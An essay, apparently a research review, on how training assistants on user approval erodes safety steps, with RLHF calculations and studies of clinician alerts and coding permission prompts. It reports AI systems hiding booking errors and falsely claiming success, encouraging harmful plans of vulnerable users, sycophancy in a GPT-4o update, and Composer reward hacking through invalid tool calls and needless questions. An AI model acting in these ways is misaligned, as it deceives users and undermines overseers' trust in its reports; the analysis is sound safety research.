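A randomized trial at Penda later in 2025 tested a nearly identical tool without special incentives to use it. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them.

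| | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| **Panel's view of the advice** | |
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| **Clinician's response** | |
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel therefore judged 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The other 82 alerts fell short of that standard, but clinicians refused 232, so they must have refused at least 150 that the panel considered sound. A system that treated each refusal as evidence of a bad alert would have been wrong about most refusals.

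The panel also judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, including decisions to follow an alert's advice as well as decisions to refuse it. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following the advice fully or in part. Some of these clinicians may have left out the most important part. Treating acceptance as approval would still have put hundreds of decisions that the experts disagreed with into the training data as good examples.

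However, even sound advice may be unimportant, and the trial found no clear benefit to patients. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favors the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, or no difference.

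Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Heeding many of the alerts that clinicians ignored might have made little difference within two weeks. The extra time didn't recur in this trial, where the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

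A separate study suggests that clinicians don't reliably filter out bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda's clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. The reviewers considered 115 of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of these and partly adopted 42, so 67 (58%) reached the final record. In 362 cases, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan of their own despite helpful advice from the AI.

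The details make this contrast less alarming. Follow-up found no injuries from the harmful recommendations, and a later audit of the most serious cases found that many were matters of judgment. In most of them, the AI had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen, rather than proposing a new danger. A clinician can "adopt" such advice without changing anything, whereas helpful advice often requires changing the plan. If clinicians accept agreement more readily than correction, training on acceptance would favor an assistant that agrees with them, which is how sycophancy develops.

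### When dismissals become labels

Developers have already built systems that learn from clinicians' responses to alerts. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital to predict whether the physician would accept or reject each alert. Its inputs included the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity.

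The model had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it had a 94% chance of ranking a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen rejected one, where guessing would give 50%. Poly and colleagues propose withholding alerts that the model predicts a physician will reject, or showing them without interrupting the physician. Each physician would also receive a weekly email about all their alerts. The email would preserve a record, but it could arrive days after a patient had taken the wrong dose.

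A system that predicts overrides accurately can still be unsafe. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, a perfect predictor of overrides would have hidden 78 of every 100 kidney alerts, including about 69 that clinicians should have heeded. If the model also uses the physician's identity, a doctor who habitually ignores good warnings would receive fewer of them. The researchers didn't measure whether the rejections were correct or whether any patients were harmed, and they had not yet put the model into use.

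*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes how a New York hospital system used clinicians' past behavior to decide when to hide reminders about the shingles vaccine. The reminders were easy to ignore, and clinicians ordered the vaccine in response to only about 5% of them. A model, retrained every day on the latest data, predicted which visits were likely to produce a response. In a test on past visits, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders that the model ranked least likely to get a response.

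During a six-week pilot, the team switched the system on and off in alternate weeks. The system suppressed 43.7% of potential reminders. Vaccine orders averaged 326 a week with it on and 331 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that hospitals can remove many reminders without a large fall in vaccination, but with only three weeks in each condition, the pilot could have missed a modest fall.

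Hiding a vaccine reminder is also less risky than hiding a warning about today's dose, because the patient can have the vaccine at the next visit, while the clinician may have no later chance to correct the dose. Chen and colleagues counted vaccine orders, which reflect patients' interests better than clicks do, but they didn't measure illness. They also acknowledge that they could not observe how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders, so even daily retraining may not reveal which ones should have been shown.

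Even a correct dismissal of an alert can become dangerous if software applies it for too long. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals often let clinicians mute such alerts for a while after a false alarm. Muting is tempting with this model, which produced about 24 false alerts for every true one when the researchers assessed each prediction separately.

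Tuttle and colleagues used data from 31,951 hospital stays to simulate what would happen if every alert silenced further alerts for that patient for eight hours. The AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alarms earlier in their stay, so muting the early alarm hides the later one, when the patient is in danger.

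No clinician dismissed an alert in this study, because the hospitals were running the model silently. The simulation also muted the model after every alert, including the correct ones, whereas clinicians would presumably mute mainly those they considered false. The result therefore doesn't measure how much harm muting causes on a ward, but it does show how a dismissal that is right in the morning can be wrong by the afternoon, which a permanent "unwanted" label cannot reflect.

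### Programmers who approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. A hurried programmer clicks "approve" because that lets the work continue, which is also why a hurried clinician dismisses a warning.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, the company commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

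Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the finding that clinicians accept fewer reminders when they receive more of them, though here the prompts accumulated within a single session.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about dangerous commands. They were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, so programmers might be more careful on real projects. Anthropic was arguing for fewer permission prompts when it published these figures, which gave it a reason to emphasize inattention. But even if programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would miss more than half.

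An approval is weak evidence that a command is safe, so a developer who treated approvals as proof of safety would mostly be learning that people click "approve". Suppose that 1 command in 100 is dangerous, an invented figure, and that people reject 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the safe ones. Before anyone looks at a command, the chance that it is dangerous is 1%. After someone approves it, the chance is still 0.89%, or 0.98% if that person catches only 5% of dangerous commands.

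Programmers are more selective about other requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They have more reason to read a plan because a bad one could waste hours of their own time. But a programmer may reject a plan simply because they want a different feature, so the higher rejection rate is evidence of attention and only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

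## How training turns a preference for speed into a habit

Training can turn a modest preference among raters into a much larger change in an assistant's behavior. In the kidney example, if 62% of clinicians prefer the immediate dose to an answer that first asks for a kidney test, training could cut how often the assistant asks for the test from 90% to 56%. The percentages are invented, but the formulas that connect them are standard in training from human preferences.

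### From a majority to a reward gap

A reward model has to convert raters' choices into scores. Developers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a score and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Let *P* be the share of raters who prefer the immediate dose, and let Δ be its score minus the score of the answer that asks for the test. The model assumes that

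*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

where ln is the natural logarithm. An even split would give a gap of zero and a 90% majority a gap of 2.2, so 0.49 is fairly small.

### From the gap to the assistant's behavior

During reinforcement learning, developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting version, because a model that pursues a score without limit may find strange ways to raise it. Training therefore maximizes

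average reward − τ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's. The strength of the penalty for moving is τ, which is 0.25 in this example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem to explain why models often become more sycophantic after training on human preferences. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

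starting probability × exp(reward / τ)

Let *q*₀ be the probability that the assistant asks for the test before training, and *q*₁ the probability afterward. Dividing the formula for asking by the formula for the immediate dose gives the new odds:

*q*₁ / (1 − *q*₁) = *q*₀ / (1 − *q*₀) × exp(−Δ / τ)

An assistant that asks 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in favor of asking. Training multiplies these odds by exp(−0.49 / 0.25), or about 0.14, which lowers them to 1.27 to 1, so the assistant now asks 56% of the time.

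The change is so large because dividing by 0.25 is the same as multiplying by 4. The raters favored the immediate dose by 62 to 38, and training applies that ratio four times. With a stronger penalty, training would apply it fewer times.

| Penalty strength (τ) | Training multiplies the odds of asking by | Assistant then asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 85% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 56% |
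| 0.1 | 0.007 | 6% |

The effect of training also depends on how often the assistant asked beforehand. With the penalty at 0.25, an assistant that asked 99% of the time would still ask 93% of the time, while one that asked half the time would drop to 12%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, which increases least when the model is nearly certain of its answer before training.

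Repeated rounds of feedback and training can wear down even a strong habit. If the developer started again from the 56% assistant and collected new ratings from equally hurried clinicians, a second round of training would cut the figure to 15% and a third to about 2.5%.

These calculations assume that the assistant has only two possible answers, the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, training finds the best solution, and no other reward is involved. Shapira and colleagues make similar simplifications and warn that real training could behave differently. The 56% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting how any product will behave.

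Whether training makes the assistant ask more or less often depends on more than which option most raters prefer. Suppose the assistant can word the immediate answer in ten equally likely ways, and one is so reckless that 99% of raters prefer the question. That strong objection offsets the mild preference for the other nine, so the average gap is about zero and light training would barely change how often the assistant asks. But at a penalty of 0.25, training would remove the reckless wording and favor the other nine, and the assistant would end up asking only 59% of the time. Raters who object only to the most obviously dangerous answers may therefore teach an assistant to word its answers more carefully while still skipping the test.

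### Why more ratings do not help

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 62% more precise. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 ratings and about 1 point with 10,000. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, which removes this random error, but the bias toward agreement remains.

Careless ratings do less damage than ratings with a shared bias toward speed, which can reverse the preference of unhurried clinicians rather than just weaken it. In the earlier example of rating under pressure, 70% of unhurried clinicians preferred the kidney question, but only 20% of hurried ones did. The immediate dose would get its 62% majority if hurried clinicians supplied 64% of the ratings. If that 64% came from people clicking at random instead, the question would still win with 57% of the votes, and training would raise the assistant's rate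 of asking from 90% to 97%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that neural networks can often tolerate many random labeling mistakes, but that consistent mistakes push the model in one direction. In their illustration, a bias moves an even split to 53%. If 53% of clinicians preferred the immediate dose, the assistant in the example would go from asking 90% of the time to 85%. A developer would need about 1,100 ratings to distinguish 53% from an even split.

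### Gaps in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

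They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which selects for reward without changing the model's weights. Choosing from more responses made a sycophantic choice more likely where the reward model favored agreement and less likely where it favored correction. This supports the third premise, that training makes favored behavior more common, but it also means that pursuing reward improves an assistant wherever the scores are right.

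The test measured agreement with factual mistakes, not how often reward models favor skipping a safety step. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this. If they are right, it matters for practitioners, who usually rate answers to their own questions.

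### How a safety reward can cancel the gap

Suppose experts supply a second reward, for safety, that scores the request for a kidney test 0.49 higher than the immediate dose. If the developer adds this to the reward from users, the gap disappears and the assistant keeps asking 90% of the time. The developer can also give the safety reward more or less weight.

| Weight on the safety reward | Remaining gap in favor of the immediate dose | Assistant asks |
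|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.49 | 98% of the time |
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 67% |
| 0 | 0.49 | 56% |

A developer can dilute the safety reward without changing it by adding what may seem to be just a useful measure of satisfaction. Suppose the team adds another signal from the same clinicians, such as whether they send an irritated follow-up, and it favors the immediate dose by another 0.49. The users' two signals now outweigh the safety reward by 0.49, and the assistant goes back to asking 56% of the time.

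A safety reward also has no effect if it gives both answers the same score. This could easily happen if it penalizes dangerous statements, because the standard dose is correct for most patients. The danger comes from the question the answer leaves out, so the reward has to penalize that omission.

Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making an unwanted behavior more common. It applies to answers that show the behavior, and in the two-answer example it equals the gap, 0.49. Using the smallest penalty keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from users' other preferences. However, the method needs a reliable way to detect the behavior, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tried their version in training, although they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

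### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what training on user feedback can do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked with simulated users about booking tickets, personal temptations such as gambling, risky decisions and politics.

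In most of these conversations, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up votes and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down votes. They trained the assistant on both groups, collected conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method uses separate good and bad examples, so raters don't need to compare two answers.

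In the booking task, the user asked the assistant to book something, such as three tickets to a Broadway show, and the booking software returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to hide the error. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as though it had never tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

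Like a question about kidneys, an error message is unwelcome now but useful later. The user with no tickets finds out at the theater, after the rating has already shaped the assistant. The task was also harsher than ordinary work because the software always failed and its error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets, which may have left the assistant few honest ways to please the user.

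### Learning whom to please

In another version of the experiment, only some users rewarded harmful answers. These users described temptations such as drinking or stealing, and the assistant saw background notes that called them gullible or too dependent on its advice. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

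When the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to use color as its cue. In another test, half of the users were vulnerable, but their opening messages were identical to everyone else's, so the assistant had to infer which users were vulnerable from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

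An assistant for clinicians might similarly learn to skip the kidney question only for people who write short, impatient messages. Suppose it asks the most hurried 2% of clinicians 5% of the time and still asks the rest 90% of the time. The overall rate would be 88.3%, and a developer who monitored only the average would probably miss the change. Williams and colleagues had this problem with standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original.

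### Mixed results from two safeguards

Williams and colleagues first tried adding general safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the assistant from encouraging harmful plans. But they improved its scores on the standard tests, which made a harmful model look safer.

One possible reason, based on the reward calculation, is that safety examples cancel a gap only if they distinguish between the answers users are comparing, and a general collection may contain few cases like theirs. A hospital's assistant could likewise be trained to refuse to help poisoners without learning anything about kidney tests.

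The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This filtering often helped, but none of the versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely reporting success, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead. The judge missed many of these cases, even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it counted as deception.

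The judge was better at recognizing harmful answers about personal temptations and politics, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline answers that passed. Even after a filter removes the worst examples, the rest may have earned high ratings for milder forms of the same behavior.

### What simulated users leave open

The experiment is good evidence that training can find and strengthen whatever behavior its raters reward, including behavior that earlier safety training discouraged. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights. But we can't use simulated users to estimate how often real people reward harmful answers, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what these users liked. The simulated users also lacked professional duties, colleagues who might warn them, and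 months in which to notice that the assistant was unreliable.

Williams and colleagues acknowledged that some of their situations were unrealistic and said they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it does. They considered repeating the experiment with real people too costly and possibly unethical. They also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from human evaluators, but bugs later found in that study's code have weakened this support.

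There is no known replication with real users, but a later experiment tested the same idea in other settings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion weights to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They measured five kinds of harmful content in each model's output and found increases in nine of the ten cases, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. For example, the share of Qwen3-8B's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was disinformation in Llama-3.1-8B's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

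El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the simulated customers' tastes partly matched real people's. This doesn't show that people preferred being misled, because misrepresentation in the model's pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, and most of its advantage must have come from something else. Training on approval can make an assistant both more appealing and slightly less honest, even if dishonesty isn't the main reason for its appeal.

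### Learning from a single verdict

Users rarely rate several answers to the same question, which limits what a developer can learn from each user. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to learn more from feedback on a single attempt. After an agent completes a task, the user scores the work and comments on it. The original version of the model then writes scoring criteria based on the task, the agent's work and the user's feedback. Later, the agent makes seven more attempts at the task in a copy of the user's workspace, and the original model scores them using those criteria.

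The agent trains only on the seven new attempts. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The user never sees these attempts, but the user's verdict helps determine all seven scores.

In the kidney example, a clinician might give a low score and write "just give me the dose." If this became one of the criteria, an attempt that skipped the kidney question would score higher. Suppose six of the seven attempts ask the question and score 0.6, while the seventh skips it and scores 0.8. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores, which gives the seventh attempt +2.4 and the others −0.4 each. These values would be the same if the seventh had scored only 0.62. A slight preference can therefore have as much influence as a strong one when the attempts' scores don't differ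 for any other reason.

Tan and colleagues tested the method with a small Gemma 4 model on tasks such as checking a research paper's claims against its code. After 1,800 tasks, the model's score on new tasks had risen from 21.3 to 41.2 out of 100. When the model trained only on attempts the user had judged, its score reached 37.0.

It was also robust to bad comments. When the researchers made comments deliberately misleading on 80% of tasks, the model still reached 29.0 after 320 tasks, compared with 28.2 when it received no feedback. They say this is partly because the model that writes the criteria also reads the task and its files, so it can recover many of the real requirements. This suggests that one hasty verdict won't necessarily spoil everything the agent learns from it.

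However, a preference for speed would be harder to correct. The misleading comments came with accurate scores, whereas a hurried clinician would probably give the kidney question a bad comment and a low score. The comments also misled the model on randomly chosen tasks, while hurried clinicians might object to the same question every time. And a request for a dose doesn't mention a kidney test, so rereading it may not reveal that the test was needed. The users in this experiment were also simulated and had access to the correct scoring criteria, so they were much better informed than most people who click a thumbs-down.

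Feedback from a few users can also affect everyone else who uses the same model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers.

### Memory without training

A workaround saved in an assistant's memory can outlast the reason for it. On a busy morning, a clinician might say, "Give me the dose first today. I've already checked everyone's kidneys." If the assistant records this as "Give doses without asking about kidney function," it could skip the question next month, when nobody has checked.

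In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat what earned them good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and their ratings. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied the highly rated behavior against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the models did so. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and deep breathing, which had earned good ratings before.

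The researchers designed these records to tempt the models, so the figures don't show how often ordinary use would create such records. In a simulation that let the records build up naturally, a customer service agent behaved consistently for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds far too readily. A single rating can become an example in the agent's memory that it consults every time, whereas one rating among thousands would hardly affect the reward calculation.

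More recently, in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two popular agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim in one conversation and asked related questions in a new one. The agent could carry the claim over only by writing it down. When it had done so, its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases, compared with 35.6% when it had not.

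Some of that difference could arise because agents save the claims they were already likely to accept. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the failure rate was still 28 points higher in runs where the agent saved the claim. The claims were about things like personal preferences and social situations, so the study is only indirect evidence about medical or programming workarounds.

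The agents saved a claim much more often when the user presented it as a procedure to follow in future than as a personal opinion. The rate rose from 23% to 57% of runs for Hermes-Agent and from 7% to 77% for OpenClaw. An agent might therefore not save a clinician's passing complaint about the kidney question, but it probably would save "always give me the dose first". In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by recording an opinion as a fact.

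Newer models fail much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for its GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models in the study, failures were still more than twice as common when the agent had saved the claim (40.8%) as when it had not (16.8%). Failure rates can be much higher when researchers write the memories themselves. *PersistBench* (2026) gave 18 models memories that might encourage sycophancy, and most failed more than 90% of the time.

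A user can find and correct a bad note, unlike a change to the weights. Mao and colleagues tested several corrections on one model. When the user took back the claim in conversation, failures in Hermes-Agent fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note reduced them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified reduced them to 27.8%. Shao and colleagues used a similar instruction to cut harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

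An agent may not forget something when asked to. After two requests to correct or delete a claim, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the agents' notes. A clinician who regretted telling an assistant to skip the kidney question would need to open its memory and check whether the instruction was still there.

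## Two deployed systems trained on user reactions

Experiments with simulated users do not show whether a company's tests and other rewards would stop a bad habit before release. OpenAI and Cursor have each described a case in which real users' reactions helped change a widely used model. ChatGPT became too agreeable, and Cursor's coding model began asking too many questions.

### The GPT-4o update

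In April 2025, about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, which then ran on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in less than a year. For each one, it tested many small changes separately, then combined them. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

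OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had seen enough of this behavior to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it said that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that the new reward had probably made the problem worse, because users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. This resembles the earlier calculation in which an extra measure of satisfaction canceled out a safety reward.

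OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought several of them together might have made the model worse. It did not report training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed. The update is therefore strong evidence that a company can launch a worse model because users like it, but weaker evidence that training on user ratings made the model worse.

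### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

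The New York Times published a harsher account, which appears in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the same reporting, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and that management released it anyway.

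OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The disagreement matters for judging OpenAI's managers, but in both accounts people who had spent time with the model had doubts and the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

The A/B test had not malfunctioned. It was meant to find out whether users liked the model, and they did.

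A version that no longer asked about kidney function might also have passed OpenAI's safety tests. At the time, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do directly, and a clinician who wants a dose isn't malicious. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, including some about health. It might have noticed the missing kidney question if a prompt had called for it, but the standard dose would usually look correct.

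Flattery was also easy to notice. The Decoder describes a massive backlash, which put pressure on OpenAI to act. People are much less likely to post complaints about a question an assistant didn't ask, so an update that dropped the kidney question could have stayed in use far longer than five days.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgment or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

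These rules would have given the expert testers a better chance of stopping the April update. They would help with a missing safety step only if someone noticed it or had written a test for it. A sycophancy test might check whether the model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, but a clinician who asks for a standard dose may not have made one.

OpenAI has been less specific about how it now uses feedback. One employee, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, admitted that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated users' reactions. In its first account, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback, but did not explain how. It also said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI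 was still learning from users in 2026, when it credited their feedback for GPT‑5.3 Instant.

Measuring whether users return over time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the August statement, OpenAI said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. According to the employees, HH did well on daily returns. A clinician who never learns of the harm could also return every day to an assistant that doesn't ask about kidneys.

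A faulty reward can keep affecting later models even after a company finds it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward, designed for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, that made models mention goblins and similar creatures too often. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. User feedback didn't cause this habit, and employees spotted it immediately because goblins are conspicuous. A habit of leaving something out could pass to later models with less chance of anyone noticing.

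### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, far more often. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with the current version. The company updates the model's weights, tests whether the new version is significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

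The speed lets Cursor train the model on reactions to its recent behavior, because reactions to an older version may no longer apply. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and the company needs large batches to see any progress. Cursor uses real programmers' reactions because the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than the computer that runs the code.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the number of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how large these gains are in practice. It also didn't explain why the model became faster. Composer may have cut unnecessary work, or it may have run fewer checks. Hurried programmers could like either change, but running fewer checks would be a safety concern.

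People also adapt to a model during an A/B test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model can raise its overall score without getting better at any particular request, if it leads users to send more of the requests it already handles well. For example, programmers might learn that Composer is bad at reorganizing databases and stop asking it to, so more of its edits would survive. Adaptation can also hide an improvement until users discover what the new model can do.

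The same problem would complicate any count of skipped safety questions. Clinicians who expect a question about kidney function may start including the test result in their first message. The assistant would then have a good reason to ask less often. A developer would have to check whether the assistant still asks when the result is missing.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, Composer makes a tool call, a request in a format that the software can process. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure would not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

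Discarding those examples rewarded the model for breaking its own requests, though it must have seemed like ordinary data cleaning. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it discarded conversations that ended without a dose. An assistant that expected a bad rating could then avoid it by failing to finish.

The other exploit is the reverse of the concern about kidney tests. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

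The company couldn't penalize every question, because it wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous. Cursor hasn't published its formula, but invented numbers can show the difficulty. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 3 if they reject it. An edit with a 70% chance of being kept earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. If asking a question scores 0, the model scores higher by asking, even though most programmers would have kept the edit.

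| Chance that the programmer keeps the edit | Average reward for editing | If a question costs nothing | If a question costs 0.5 | If a question costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8 | Edit | Edit | Edit |
| 70% | −0.2 | Ask | Edit | Edit |
| 50% | −1.0 | Ask | Ask | Edit |

A penalty of 0.5 for asking removes the needless question but keeps the one about an edit that is as likely as not to be wrong. A penalty of 2 removes both, so a developer who overcorrects for needless questions could create an assistant that asks too few.

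None of these settings ensures that the model asks a safety question about an edit that programmers like. Suppose Composer writes a web page that shows customers' records, and 95% of programmers would keep the code. A careful colleague would ask whether people who haven't logged in should be able to see the page. In the table, the model never asks, because the reward depends on how likely the programmer is to reject the edit, not on the damage it might do.

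### What programmers want, and when they find out

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will object to cheating that would earn a higher score in a simulation. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, "climbing it, by definition, leads to a better model."

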